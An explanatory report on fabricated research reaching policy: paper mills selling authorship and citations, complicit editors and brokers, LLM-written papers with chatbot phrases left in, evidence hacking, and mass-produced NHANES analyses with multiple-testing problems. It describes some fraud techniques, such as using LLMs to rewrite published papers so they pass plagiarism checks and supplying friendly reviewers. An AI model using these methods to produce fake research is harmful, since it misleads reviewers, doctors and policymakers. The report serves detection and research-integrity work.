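# Machine-generated fabrication in the scientific literature that informs policy

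## How research reaches policy, and what counts as fabrication

Machine-generated fabrication in science is the use of software to produce papers, references, data or images that look like the product of research but have no research behind them. Fake studies are older than artificial intelligence (AI). Wittau and Seifert (2024), in *How to fight fake papers*, give the well-known example of the fraudulent study that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. AI has made fake studies much easier to produce. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems trained on text to produce text. They can write a fluent scientific article with tables and a bibliography in minutes, whether or not anyone did the work it describes.

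Fabricated research matters outside universities because governments and doctors act on published research, mostly indirectly. A doctor follows a guideline written by a panel that read a review of the evidence. The review was based on journal articles, and the journals' editors read what researchers sent them. At each step, someone checks part of the work and trusts the rest. Suppose a hospital team reports that a cheap drug cut deaths from sepsis in a trial of 200 patients. The report would have to pass several checks before it changed treatment, and a report of a trial that never took place would face the same ones.

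### From manuscript to journal

The team writes a manuscript and submits it to a journal. An editor reads it and either rejects it or sends it out for peer review, in which a few researchers from the same field comment on it and advise whether to publish. The team may also post the manuscript online as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. The National Library of Medicine's *Disclaimer* for its literature databases cautions that any part of a preprint, including its results and conclusions, may change after peer review.

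Peer reviewers have traditionally assessed the importance of the research question, the suitability of the methods, the risk of bias and the quality of the writing. *Trustworthiness assessment of published clinical trials*, a literature review, lists these criteria and reports that fraud was largely neglected until recently for lack of awareness, tools and training. A reviewer of the sepsis trial would reasonably ask whether 200 patients were enough, or whether the nurses knew who was getting the drug, but would assume that the 200 patients existed.

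Reviewers seldom see a paper's raw data, the individual measurements behind its averages and graphs. Wager (2013), in *Show us the data (part 2)*, granted that stricter review may catch arithmetical errors and that checklists improve the reporting of methods, but thought it unrealistic to expect either to stop deliberate fabrication. Wager therefore backed a new policy at the medical journal *The BMJ* that required raw data, because it would give readers a better chance of finding both fraud and honest mistakes.

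Journals still disagree about how far to go in asking authors for data. In *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data*, Sachinidis, Albrecht and Hengstler (2026) write as editors of *EXCLI Journal* that they have received manuscripts they seriously suspected of resting on invented data. Some had a relevant question, consistent figures and conclusions that seemed to follow. The editors noticed small oddities only when they looked more closely, and these proved nothing in themselves. The obvious next step is to ask for the data, but most authors are honest and may take the request as an accusation. In recent months, three groups told the journal that their institutions' rules forbade them to share individual patient data. The editors accept that such rules may protect patients, but they want to see the rule in writing and hold that it should not keep editors and reviewers from checking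 the data.

Wittau and Seifert recount how one journal editor, Miyakawa, asked for the original data behind 41 submissions that had looked odd. The researchers withdrew 21 of the papers without sending any data and sent inadequate data for another 19, leaving one. Miyakawa suspected that some of the papers were made up, though missing data can also result from sloppy record-keeping. Because Miyakawa asked only about submissions that looked odd, the results don't show how common such problems are in journals generally.

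References get even less attention. A paper may cite dozens of works, and reviewers seldom look up every one. An invented citation can also look right at a glance. *Confabulated references in the age of AI* points out that such citations often carry the names of real authors and journals. The European Association of Science Editors (EASE) says in its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) that authors should read and verify the references they list. In practice, reviewers trust that authors have done this.

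If a published paper turns out to be unsound, the journal can issue a correction or a retraction, which is a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper. Retraction comes about 34 months after publication on average, and may take more than a decade for authors with many retractions, according to Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. Until then, other researchers can cite the paper and build on it in good faith.

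### Into the databases

Policy advisers mostly find papers by searching an index. The main one in medicine is PubMed, which the US National Library of Medicine runs. The library vets journals but leaves the vetting of individual papers to publishers, so a PubMed listing is weaker evidence of a paper's quality than people often assume.

The National Library of Medicine's *Journal Selection for MEDLINE* describes how the library selects journals for MEDLINE, the largest component of PubMed. At least two consultants, usually a scientist and a medical librarian, review each journal, generally reading articles from its last two years. They may consider whether another laboratory could repeat the methods, whether the articles include statements of ethical approval, and whether the references are "appropriate in number and up-to-date". The listed questions don't include whether the references exist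 or the experiments happened. The library's *Journal Selection for PMC* describes much the same process for PubMed Central (PMC), the library's archive of full-text articles.

Once the library accepts a journal, it does not judge each article. According to its disclaimer, it relies on publishers to find problems and submit corrections and retractions. Papers can also enter the databases through a public archive, where some research funders, including the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), require the researchers they fund to deposit their work. These papers are included even if the library has never reviewed the journal, or has reviewed it and found it below standard. NIH tells users of its analytics service that most, but not all, of the literature in PubMed has been peer reviewed, and that the level of review varies between journals.

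Google Scholar, the free academic search engine, has fewer requirements. Under its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, an author can upload a PDF to a personal website with the title in large type at the top, the authors' names beneath it and a "References" section at the end. Google's software should normally find and list the paper within several weeks. The site has to consist mainly of scholarly articles, but the other requirements concern file formats, links and page layout. Updates to papers already in the index usually take six to nine months, so a retraction warning added to a paper's web page could take that long to show up.

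Much of what Google Scholar lists comes from established journals, but searchers cannot easily separate it from the rest because the interface has no filter for peer-reviewed work. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, a 2024 study of papers containing telltale chatbot phrases, found them among the ordinary results. Many also had several copies on other sites, which a retraction by the original journal would not affect.

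### Reviews, guidelines and government reports

One trial of 200 patients should not change medical practice by itself, and it usually does not. It first goes into a systematic review, which uses a stated method to gather and assess all the research on a question. Many systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies into one estimate.

Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, describe the established steps for reviewing clinical trials as identifying every eligible trial, appraising each one with a risk-of-bias tool and combining the results. A risk-of-bias tool is a structured set of questions about whether the way a study was run could have skewed its result, such as whether the doctors knew in advance which treatment the next patient would get, or whether many patients dropped out. The reviewer answers from the published report, so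 anybody who invents a trial can write a report with all the right answers in it. Wilkinson and colleagues note that these tools were never meant to find false data and do not appear to find them. Thorough searching makes the problem worse, because a search that finds every eligible trial will also find the fake ones.

Reviewers can look for retraction notices, but retractions take so long that the absence of one is weak evidence that a trial is sound. Wilkinson and colleagues have developed a separate set of 21 checks that reviewers can use to judge whether a trial is believable before they assess bias. They stress that doubting a trial is not the same as accusing someone of misconduct, because honest error can make a trial as unreliable as fraud can.

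The last step is to make a decision based on the research. A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations to doctors, usually from a professional society or a health agency. The people who write it weigh the benefits and harms reported in the reviews, and they have had no contact with the original patients. Regulators and government report writers use the same literature. Sometimes they commission a systematic review of it, and sometimes they skip that step and cite papers they found in a search.

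Fabricated research has reached policy without the help of AI. Wittau and Seifert list the case of a scientist accused of falsifying data in more than 90 publications, whose studies led UK guidelines to recommend hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid that doctors give by drip. Mo and colleagues argue that too much of the checking now falls on systematic reviewers, who often lack the tools and training for it. They want publishers to screen more before publication, databases to display retractions and other warnings in a standard form, and guideline bodies to reconsider a recommendation when problems emerge in a review that supports it.

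### Assistance, carelessness, fraud and worthless analysis

In its broad sense, fabrication means presenting something as research when it has no real study, data or source behind it, whether deliberately or through unchecked use of AI. People often confuse it with other things that AI does to papers, so four cases need to be distinguished.

| What happened | Example | Is there something real behind the claims? |
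|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted writing of real research | A team runs a trial and has an LLM tidy the English | Yes |
| Careless use of AI | The same team lets the LLM supply background references and never looks them up; two do not exist | For the trial, yes; for the two references, no |
| Deliberate fabrication | Somebody has an LLM invent the trial, the patients and the results | No |
| Real but worthless analysis | A program tests pairs of variables in a public dataset until something correlates, and an LLM writes it up | Yes, though the result may mean nothing |

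Journals broadly accept AI use that authors declare. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, lets authors use AI but makes humans responsible for everything they submit. The ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work. Undeclared use is a failure of disclosure, but it does not show that no research was done. In the Google Scholar study, researchers called papers "GPT-fabricated" because they contained undeclared chatbot text. The researchers did not establish whether a real study lay behind each paper, so some may be badly written reports of genuine work.

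The author's state of mind separates carelessness from fraud, and a finding of misconduct under US rules depends on it. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees misconduct cases in research that the US Public Health Service supports. ORI (2025) defines fabrication narrowly, as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". A finding of misconduct requires that the person departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Honest error is not misconduct. Acting recklessly means proceeding "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

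"Honest error" is a weak defence for an author who pasted in a chatbot's references without checking them, because the risk is known by now. The ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* warns that AI output can sound authoritative and be wrong, and EASE gives the same warning about citations in particular. But a reference in an introduction is not obviously "data or results", so the author might fall outside ORI's definition of fabrication, however careless they had been. Although the distinction matters a great deal to the author, a guideline panel that relies on the reference is misled either way, which is the reason for a broad definition that covers both cases.

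A worthless analysis is harder to classify. In *AI-Generated Scientific Papers*, Bernard (2026), writing as editor-in-chief of the journal *eNeuro*, argues that a statistically valid result isn't science if an automated pipeline extracted it from a public database, because nobody wondered about anything and so the thinking essential to science is missing. But Bernard also concedes that there is no correct answer to what a journal should do with such manuscripts, and that fraud is becoming hard to distinguish from legitimate but uninspired research.

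Thinking is a poor test for policy purposes, because an editor cannot observe it and the test would reject sound work as well as bad. AI systems now produce valid results, including proofs of open mathematical problems that proof-checking software has verified step by step, and such a proof is valid whether or not anyone was curious. All the evidence for a proof is on the page. The report of the sepsis trial, however, is worth something only if 200 people were treated and somebody recorded what happened to them, which careful reading cannot establish. The fault lies in claiming a study, data or a source that does not exist, not in machine authorship. By that standard, the worthless analysis is not fabrication if somebody ran the numbers as described, though it can still mislead and still takes up reviewers' time.

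### What can be fabricated, and who is misled

A whole paper can be fabricated, from the hypothesis to the acknowledgements. Paper mills, businesses that produce manuscripts in bulk and sell authorship of them, were selling such papers before LLMs existed. A paper can also use a real dataset but report an analysis that nobody ran. A related case is the formulaic paper, one of many near-identical analyses made by swapping variables in the same template and dataset. Its numbers may be correct, but its stated reason for asking the question was added afterwards from the template.

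A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. It is called a hallucinated reference when an LLM invented it. Miscitation is citing a real work that does not support the claim, so checking that the work exists will not catch it. An otherwise genuine paper can also contain made-up data or images, such as blood results from patients who never gave blood. Synthetic data come from a model rather than from measurement. They have honest uses when authors declare them, but presenting them as observations is fabrication.

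Fabricated papers can mislead two kinds of reader. The first is policymakers, along with the doctors, officials and journalists who depend on them. Most of the damage they face can arise without coordination, from authors who want publications. The Google Scholar study also raised a worse possibility, which it called evidence hacking: the deliberate, coordinated manipulation of the evidence that a society relies on. It identified health and the environment as likely targets. The study documented questionable papers on those subjects and traced their spread, but it did not document a coordinated campaign.

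The second kind of reader is AI systems. LLMs train on text that includes scientific papers, and many research tools now search the literature and summarise what they find. If a fabricated paper is in the training text or the search results, an AI system can repeat the paper's claims confidently, without the odd table or unfamiliar journal name that might have made a human reader hesitate. Human readers also get more of their evidence through these systems each year, and an official drafting a report may well have asked a chatbot for it.

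## Paper mills and papers written by language models

Paper mills make money by selling authorship. Their customers are students, doctors and academics whose institutions count publications when awarding degrees, posts and promotions. In *Fake publications in biomedical science*, Sabel, Knaack and colleagues (2025) give the example of Beijing, where the municipal health authorities require doctors to have a fixed number of first-author papers in indexed journals before promotion. A surgeon who operates all week and has no laboratory may find it easier to buy the papers than to write them. Such a customer needs a paper in a journal that counts towards promotion and has little reason to care about its content.

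### From topic to manuscript

A paper mill needs topics that support many papers differing only in detail, and cancer genetics has plenty. Human cells make well over a thousand kinds of microRNA, short molecules that help control genes. A writer can fill in the template "microRNA A drives cancer B by acting on gene C" thousands of times, and few reviewers will know enough about any one combination to object.

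Retraction rates suggest that paper mills target some subfields more than others. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared neighbouring subfields of RNA biology in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*. The share of papers that journals later retracted peaked at about 4% a year in research on microRNAs and cancer, but was about 0.1% in research on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. Correction rates were similar in all the subfields, between 1.5% and 2.5%, so closer checking of microRNA papers probably doesn't explain the difference. Sabel and colleagues suggest that laboratory work also attracts mills because it does not need the ethics approval that a clinical trial does.

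Paper mills used to rely on people to prepare manuscripts. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account, describes mills that employed PhDs to do this and now also use AI to write articles. In 2022 a mill in Guangzhou, China, emailed Sabel, who edits a biomedical journal, to propose a partnership. When Sabel played along and asked questions, the mill claimed to have 100 full-time employees and more than 300 freelancers, and to handle over 100 manuscripts a month. The figures may be exaggerated, since they were part of a sales pitch, but the mill also sent copies of 98 papers that it said it had helped to publish.

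Mills also appear to reuse figures, which take work to make. Richardson and colleagues mapped image sharing among 2,213 papers that readers had reported for sharing images with other papers. The reports came from PubPeer, a website where people comment on published research. Papers that shared images had mostly appeared around the same time and with the same publishers. A mill would leave that pattern if it illustrated a batch of papers from one stock of pictures and placed them together. Journals had retracted only 34% of the reported papers, even though two different experiments cannot produce the same photograph.

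### Authorship for sale

The mill then sells places on the author list, often in public. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven businesses operating from India, Iraq, Uzbekistan, Latvia, Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Three advertised on the messaging app Telegram and four on their own websites. The Latvian business listed 178 topics in a searchable table, with up to eight places on each paper and a button labelled "BUY".

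First authorship of a paper cost $1,032 on average, with a median of $788, and prices ran from $57 to $5,631. Later author positions cost less, with a median of $676 for second author and $420 for fifth. One Indian business also sold authorship of textbooks, places on patents and a "national" award.

The advertisements promise a place in an index more than in a particular journal. Of these advertisements, 12,012 mention the commercial journal index Scopus or one of its ratings, and 5,136 mention its rival, Web of Science. Only 21 mention PubMed or MEDLINE. Mill papers can still end up in PubMed, since many journals appear in more than one index.

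Four of the seven businesses never name the journal. In an earlier study, *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021), Abalkina followed a Russian firm that named it only after payment. Before paying, customers saw the topic, the price, the number of places, the journal's region and ranking, and an approximate publication date. The firm claimed on its website to have sold 5,961 places by March 2022.

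This secrecy makes it hard to match an advertisement to a published paper, and mills sometimes change the text before publication to protect their clients. When the Russian business in the 2026 study realised that researchers were watching its site, it added 17,763 fake contracts with titles taken from published articles. Richardson and colleagues could identify the fakes because they had a price of zero and a purchase button that did not work.

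Researchers can sometimes match authorship advertisements to published papers. Abalkina has linked roughly 1,000 advertisements to more than 400 published papers, of which journals have retracted only 70, according to Drug Discovery News' *Weekly Rundown*. For Better Science's *Schneider Shorts 1 May 2026* (2026) quotes another study of authorship offers, which identified 1,720 suspect papers in 286 conference proceedings from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Suspect papers made up 23.5% of the papers at one conference. They typically had six authors, often from institutions with no obvious connection.

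These prices may not hold for other paper mills, because Richardson, Hong and Abalkina chose seven businesses whose advertisements were easy to collect and process, and none of them is Chinese. Sabel and colleagues, who worked partly from their contact with the Guangzhou mill, assumed a price of $10,000 per fake paper when they estimated the mills' revenue from biomedicine at about $1 billion a year. At the median advertised prices, the first five author positions on a paper together bring in about $3,000, which would cut that estimate by more than two thirds. Both prices could be right for their own markets, since a 2013 investigation found a Chinese firm charging between $1,600 and $26,300 for authorship.

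### Reviewers, editors and brokers

Editors reject most mill manuscripts, according to *Journal of Global Health's GUidelines for Authors on Requesting and DIsclosing changes*. A mill that has promised a customer a publication date therefore has to keep submitting. Journals forbid simultaneous submissions, but an editor cannot see what other journals have received, so a mill can try several at once with little risk. Papers often end up in a different journal from the one advertised.

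A mill can improve its papers' chances of acceptance by supplying the reviewers. Many journals let authors suggest reviewers. The *Journal of Global Health*'s guidelines warn that these may be mill members who use fictitious email addresses and send the editor favourable reviews. The Guangzhou mill told Sabel that former employees of academic publishers chose its reviewers, and that alumni of two universities would review its papers in a "more friendly" way. Reliable accomplices are probably scarce, though. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024) points out that a reviewer needs time to gain a journal's trust, so a mill has good reason to reuse the same ones. Published reviews make it possible to trace these reviewers.

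A cooperative editor is worth more to a paper mill than a reviewer, because the editor decides whether to publish. The Guangzhou mill offered Sabel $1,000 per paper multiplied by the journal's impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year. At an impact factor of 2.36, the editor would receive $2,360 per paper, most of what five authors would pay at the advertised prices above. Sabel and colleagues know of at least 12 such approaches to editors, but they do not know how many editors accepted.

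In 2025, Richardson and colleagues looked for signs of cooperation in the records of *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each paper. The journal had published 276,956 articles and retracted 702, or 0.25%. The researchers tested whether each of 18,329 editors had more retractions than chance would explain, allowing for differences between years and for the false positives expected when testing thousands of people. They flagged 22 editors this way, and 33 in a second test that counted critical comments on PubPeer instead of retractions. Together with people whose own submissions went unusually often to the suspect editors, the group came to 45. They made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30.2% of those it retracted.

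That last figure is high partly because the researchers were looking for editors with many retractions. The connections between the editors are harder to explain. Twenty-five of the 45 had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted. Between 2020 and 2023, one cluster of editors, at institutions in four countries, sent most of their own submissions to one another. The journal has since retracted more than half of the papers that this cluster accepted, with nearly identical notices about authorship, competing interests and peer review. Specialists in a small field innocently choosing their colleagues could explain the submissions, since *PLOS ONE* lets authors recommend an editor, but not the retractions. Richardson and colleagues could not tell whether a commercial mill or a group of academics trading favours was behind the cluster. The same tests identified 53 editors with unusually many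 retractions at ten journals of Hindawi, a publisher known for its mass retractions.

Brokers connect the producers of papers with journals that will publish them. The 2025 study traced one called the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), whose website lists journals in which it guarantees publication. Archived copies of the site show that the list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Some of the journals print articles far outside their subject, such as one on roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV/AIDS care. The researchers suspect that 17 of the 188 journals ARDA has listed over the years are hijacked, meaning a mill has taken complete editorial control of a once legitimate journal.

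Indexes can respond by dropping a journal, which makes it useless to customers whose employers credit only indexed publications. Of the 39 journals on ARDA's 2020 list that Scopus covered, Scopus later dropped 13 (33%), compared with 0.5% of its journals overall. In May 2021 ARDA removed a group of dropped journals from its site and then added new ones, a practice Richardson and colleagues call journal hopping. Dropping a journal cuts off future sales there, but its published papers remain online for other researchers to find and cite.

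### Selling citations

Employers and funders often count citations as well as papers, and citations are also for sale. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024) documents the purchase of citations, including some supplied by a journal. A bought citation is hard to detect because it looks like any other entry in a reference list. Software that looks for self-citations will miss it because someone else wrote the citing paper.

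A mill can also have its papers cite one another, and may have to, because they rarely contain anything other researchers would want to cite. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, and colleagues found this pattern on a large scale in a 2026 study of 33,159 papers that 20 high-impact cancer journals published between 2012 and 2023. They used a machine-learning tool that scores how closely a paper resembles retracted mill papers. It flagged 4,085 of the studied papers, or 12.3% (许 [Xu], 2026, *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*, *China Science Daily*). Every journal except *Nature Cancer* had published some of the flagged papers.

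The flagged papers tended to cite other flagged papers. According to Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), they also received 50% to 100% more citations than the rest within one to three years of publication, even though fewer people read them. If they had simply been popular, one would expect them to have more readers too.

Journals also gain from this, whether or not their editors know about it. Xu reports that 57% of citations to two journals, *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*, came from flagged papers. Barnett's team estimated that mill papers may have raised the second journal's two-year citation rate, a measure similar to the impact factor, by 10% to 21% a year. The journals' publisher, BMC, was reviewing the findings in July 2026.

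Adam Day, who founded the research data company Clear Skies, has pointed out that the screening tool is known to flag some genuine papers. Barnett accepts that the 4,085 flagged papers may include real research but says the sample is large enough for the overall pattern to hold. If the tool's mistakes are random, Barnett is right, because including genuine papers in the flagged group would normally make the two groups look more alike. The objection is stronger if the tool tends to flag genuine papers on fashionable topics, which would attract extra citations legitimately, but the low readership counts against that explanation. Still, the study infers manipulation from a pattern and does not trace any payments. QUT's announcement, *Suspicious citation numbers are a red flag for research paper mill slop* (2026), calls the manipulation "likely".

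Even when papers are plainly fake, it can be unclear who arranged the citations in them. The Scientist's *Fake authors, real citations* describes a series of preprints that somebody plagiarised from real articles and posted under invented names. The preprints seem designed to raise certain researchers' citation counts. The researchers who benefited most deny involvement and say they reported the preprints themselves.

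Bought citations can mislead people outside universities because Google Scholar tends to rank highly cited papers first. An official searching for evidence on a drug could therefore see a mill paper before a sound one. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reports that papers from one suspected mill have already been cited in clinical guidelines and policy documents.

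### How fast suspect papers are multiplying

Richardson and colleagues (2025) also combined several experts' lists of suspected mill papers, 32,786 in all, and compared their growth with that of the literature as a whole. The number of suspected papers per year had been doubling every 1.5 years, the number of retractions every 3.3 years, and the total number of papers every 15 years.

If suspect papers kept doubling every 1.5 years and retractions every 3.3 years, then over ten years suspect papers would multiply by 2^(10/1.5), or about 102, and retractions by 2^(10/3.3), or about 8.2. The number of new suspect papers per retraction would therefore grow by a factor of about 12.4, for example from 1 to about 12.

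| | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect papers | 10 times as many | 102 times as many |
| Retractions | 2.9 times as many | 8.2 times as many |
| All papers | 1.3 times as many | 1.6 times as many |
| Suspect papers per retraction, starting from one | 3.5 | 12.4 |

These rates cannot last indefinitely, because they would multiply the suspect share of the literature by 64 in a decade, so a share of 2% would grow past 100%. Part of the measured growth may also come from more people looking for suspect papers, since the lists contain only those that somebody has spotted. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also note that experts believe the vast majority of mill papers remain undetected.

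Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspect papers that the researchers could find in OpenAlex, a large open index of research. This low rate does not depend on the growth estimates. The researchers expect only about a quarter of suspect papers will ever be retracted.

The projections start from 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. The rapid growth therefore began without chatbots, and the figures cannot show how much chatbots have added to it.

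### What language models changed

Before chatbots, the easy way to produce text was to copy it. To get past publishers' plagiarism checkers, which compare a manuscript with published text, mills ran copied passages through software that replaced words with synonyms. The software did not recognise technical terms and could turn "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness". Screeners call these tortured phrases. They are useful for screening because no researcher would write them and a simple text search can find them in bulk. Richardson and colleagues used them in a 2025 study to identify 183 IEEE conferences with unusually many suspect papers. The study flagged every meeting in at least seven conference series.

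If a paper mill asks an LLM for an introduction to a paper on microRNAs and liver cancer, the LLM writes new sentences with the correct terms. The plagiarism checker finds no match, and there are no odd synonyms to search for. The text also lacks the clumsy English that was always weak evidence but might have made an editor look more closely. Editors cannot treat fluent machine-written text as a warning sign either, because many honest authors use LLMs to improve their English.

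Signs of a paper mill that do not depend on wording are more durable than those that do. An editor who accepts an unusual number of bad papers still stands out, as does a paper with many citations and few readers. The classifier in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* does depend on wording. It learned from the titles and abstracts of retracted mill papers, and will probably miss more new ones if they read differently.

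Language models may also change how paper mills make money. Somebody who wants a fake paper no longer needs to hire a writer, but a chatbot cannot provide a friendly editor or a guaranteed place in an indexed journal. Mills will therefore probably earn less from writing papers and more from getting them accepted. The advertisement data do not establish whether this shift is happening. The Indian business's median price for first authorship of a textbook fell from about $180 to about $84 between June and December 2022, but the fall began before ChatGPT's release at the end of November.

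### Papers with chatbot phrases left in

Early versions of ChatGPT often used stock phrases about their own limits, and some careless authors pasted these into their papers with the rest of the text. For a while, this gave screeners a new way to detect chatbot text. In an early measurement of such text in the literature, *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider and colleagues searched for two of the phrases, "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data", and retrieved 227 papers. After reading them, they set aside 88 in which chatbot use was legitimate or declared and judged the other 139 deceptive.

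Of these 139 papers, 57% dealt with health, the environment or computing, subjects that the researchers considered both relevant to policy and open to manipulation. Computing accounted for 32 papers, the environment for 27 and health for 20. Most of the 139 were in journals outside the main indexes. Another 19 were in indexed journals, 19 were student papers and 12 were working papers, mostly preprints.

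The researchers found copies of the 20 health papers at 46 web addresses on 20 sites, and copies of the 27 environmental papers at 56 addresses on 26 sites. ResearchGate, a networking site where academics share their papers, held the most copies.

The study found only papers that still contained one of the two phrases. Anyone who read the text before submitting it would have deleted them, so 139 is a minimum for the number of papers containing chatbot text on Google Scholar at the time, and it doesn't show what proportion of papers are fabricated. The subject breakdown may not be typical either, because careless authors may work in different fields from careful ones. The phrases are also typical of chatbots from 2023 and early 2024, so the same search would probably miss most text from newer models. Retraction Watch and a project called Academ-AI keep public lists of papers with signs of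 chatbot writing, but these also depend on authors leaving visible traces.

### Evidence hacking

Haider and colleagues were less worried about the 139 papers than about evidence hacking, the coordinated manipulation of evidence, which the same tools make easier. Paper mills, however organised, do something different, because their customers want a publication and usually don't care what it concludes. An evidence hacker would want a particular conclusion, for instance that a pesticide is harmless, and many papers that appear to reach it independently.

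The distinction matters most in a meta-analysis. Fabricated results that point in different directions make the pooled estimate less certain, while those that all point the same way shift it and can make it look more certain than it should. Mill papers can also shift the estimate this way if their template always reports that the treatment worked.

The means for such a campaign already exist. A chatbot can write the papers, Google Scholar will list a PDF from a personal website, and bought citations can raise its ranking. But some of the papers in Haider and colleagues' sample seem to have been written just to pad publication lists. One group of terms in the health and environmental papers concerned fish farming and aquatic medicinal plants, which are unlikely subjects for propaganda. A campaign would also have to avoid the patterns in timing, authorship and citations that expose paper mills.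 One carefully invented study in a respected journal might influence a regulator more than many poor ones.

If a campaign did succeed, retracting the papers might not undo the harm. Haider and colleagues argue that in the movements against vaccines and climate action, retractions have often fed conspiracy theories and attracted new followers.

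## Mass-produced analyses of public health databases

Governments and universities have put large health datasets online, with enough real measurements for thousands of papers, so authors who need a publication do not have to invent data. Richardson and Spick (2025), in *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science*, point out that the resulting formulaic papers often use real data and suitable statistics but still add false discoveries to the literature.

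### From download to manuscript

The best-documented case involves the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US government survey. Every two years it recruits about 10,000 people, who answer questions, have a physical examination and take laboratory tests. The 2021–2023 survey has more than 700 variables, and anyone can download the data without registering.

Suppose an author picks vitamin C intake as the exposure and depression as the disease. The author can fetch the data with free software packages and use a standard regression to estimate how the odds of depression vary with vitamin C intake among people of similar age, sex, education and smoking habits. If the result is statistically significant, an LLM can write an introduction explaining why vitamin C might protect against depression, and then the rest of the paper. The author can then repeat the process with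 another exposure, such as blood cadmium.

Mainous (2025), in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, suspects that some groups work more systematically, building a matrix of variables and searching all the pairs for significant correlations. The same variable can serve as a predictor or an outcome. One NHANES paper links C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, to gum disease, while another uses a health behaviour index to predict C-reactive protein.

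Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, used LLMs to turn published NHANES papers into three new manuscripts, in about two hours each. Plagiarism software found overall similarity of between 14% and 26%, and no single source accounted for more than 5%, the level the researchers treated as a warning sign. To make the manuscripts look new, the team changed the group of people supposedly studied and altered the numbers to match. A paper made this way is fabricated, but it looks just like one whose author ran the regression. Because NHANES is public, a suspicious reader can at least rerun the analysis.

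### Why chance produces so many findings

Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that data at least this extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real association. One test at that threshold gives reasonable protection against chance findings, but a template lets an author run thousands of tests.

With 100 exposures and 20 outcomes, there are 2,000 pairs to test. If no exposure is related to any outcome, about 5% of the tests, or 100, will still come out significant. An author who writes up only those will have 100 papers, all reporting false findings. Now suppose that 50 of the 2,000 associations are real and that the tests detect 80% of them. The author gets 40 true findings and about 98 false ones (5% of the other 1,950), so roughly seven in ten of the papers are wrong. A reader who sees only one of the papers cannot know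 about the other tests.

A team that ran all 2,000 tests in one study would normally correct for the number of tests. The simplest method divides the significance threshold by that number, which here gives 0.000025, a threshold so strict that the team would miss many real effects. False-discovery correction is less strict and is designed to limit the expected share of false findings among the results the team declares significant, usually to 5%.

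One version, the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, also works when the tests are related to one another, as they are in a survey where the same people supply all the data. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit that depends on its rank. For rank *k* among *m* tests, the limit is

*k* × 0.05 / (*m* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*)).

The method finds the lowest-ranked result that is within its limit and accepts it along with everything above it.

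Corrections of this kind do not deal with confounding, which occurs when a third factor explains an association. People who are short of money may eat worse and also be more depressed, and many features of their diet will therefore correlate with depression however large the survey is. Maupin and colleagues give the example of an NHANES analysis in which the link between low vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and secure access to food. They found three simpler papers that reported the link. Those papers had 30 citations in total, while the more careful analysis had two.

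The US National Center for Health Statistics, which runs NHANES, explains that the survey visits selected areas instead of picking people completely at random (NCHS, 2026). An analysis that does not account for this will overstate its precision and may show differences that do not exist.

### The surge in NHANES papers

In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) identified 341 NHANES papers, in 147 journals, that each reported a significant link between a single factor and a health condition. An average of about four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Only 2 of the 25 papers published by the end of 2020 had a primary author in China, compared with 292 of the 316 published since.

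Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers. None had corrected for the tests in the other papers, so Suchak and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli method to all 28 results together. Only 13 remained significant. The highest p-value among these was 0.002, for a link with inflammatory bowel disease, against a limit of about 0.006. Muscle mass and a waist measurement, tied at 0.008, just missed a limit of about 0.007. The links that were no longer significant also included those with vitamin D, blood pressure and exposure to organophosphorus pesticides.

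The 15 results that failed may still be true, and the correction does not show whether the other 13 are useful. Suchak and colleagues accept that the right number of tests to correct for is debatable. They used 28, the number of papers they had, but if authors tried 200 exposures and published the 28 that worked, the correction should be much stricter.

Authors can also improve their chances of a statistically significant result by choosing which years to analyse. Ten consecutive two-year surveys, such as those from 1999 to 2018, contain 55 unbroken runs of years. Analysing men, women and both sexes together for each run makes 165 versions of the same question. These versions overlap heavily, so they are not independent tests, but trying them all still raises the probability of a false positive well above 5%.

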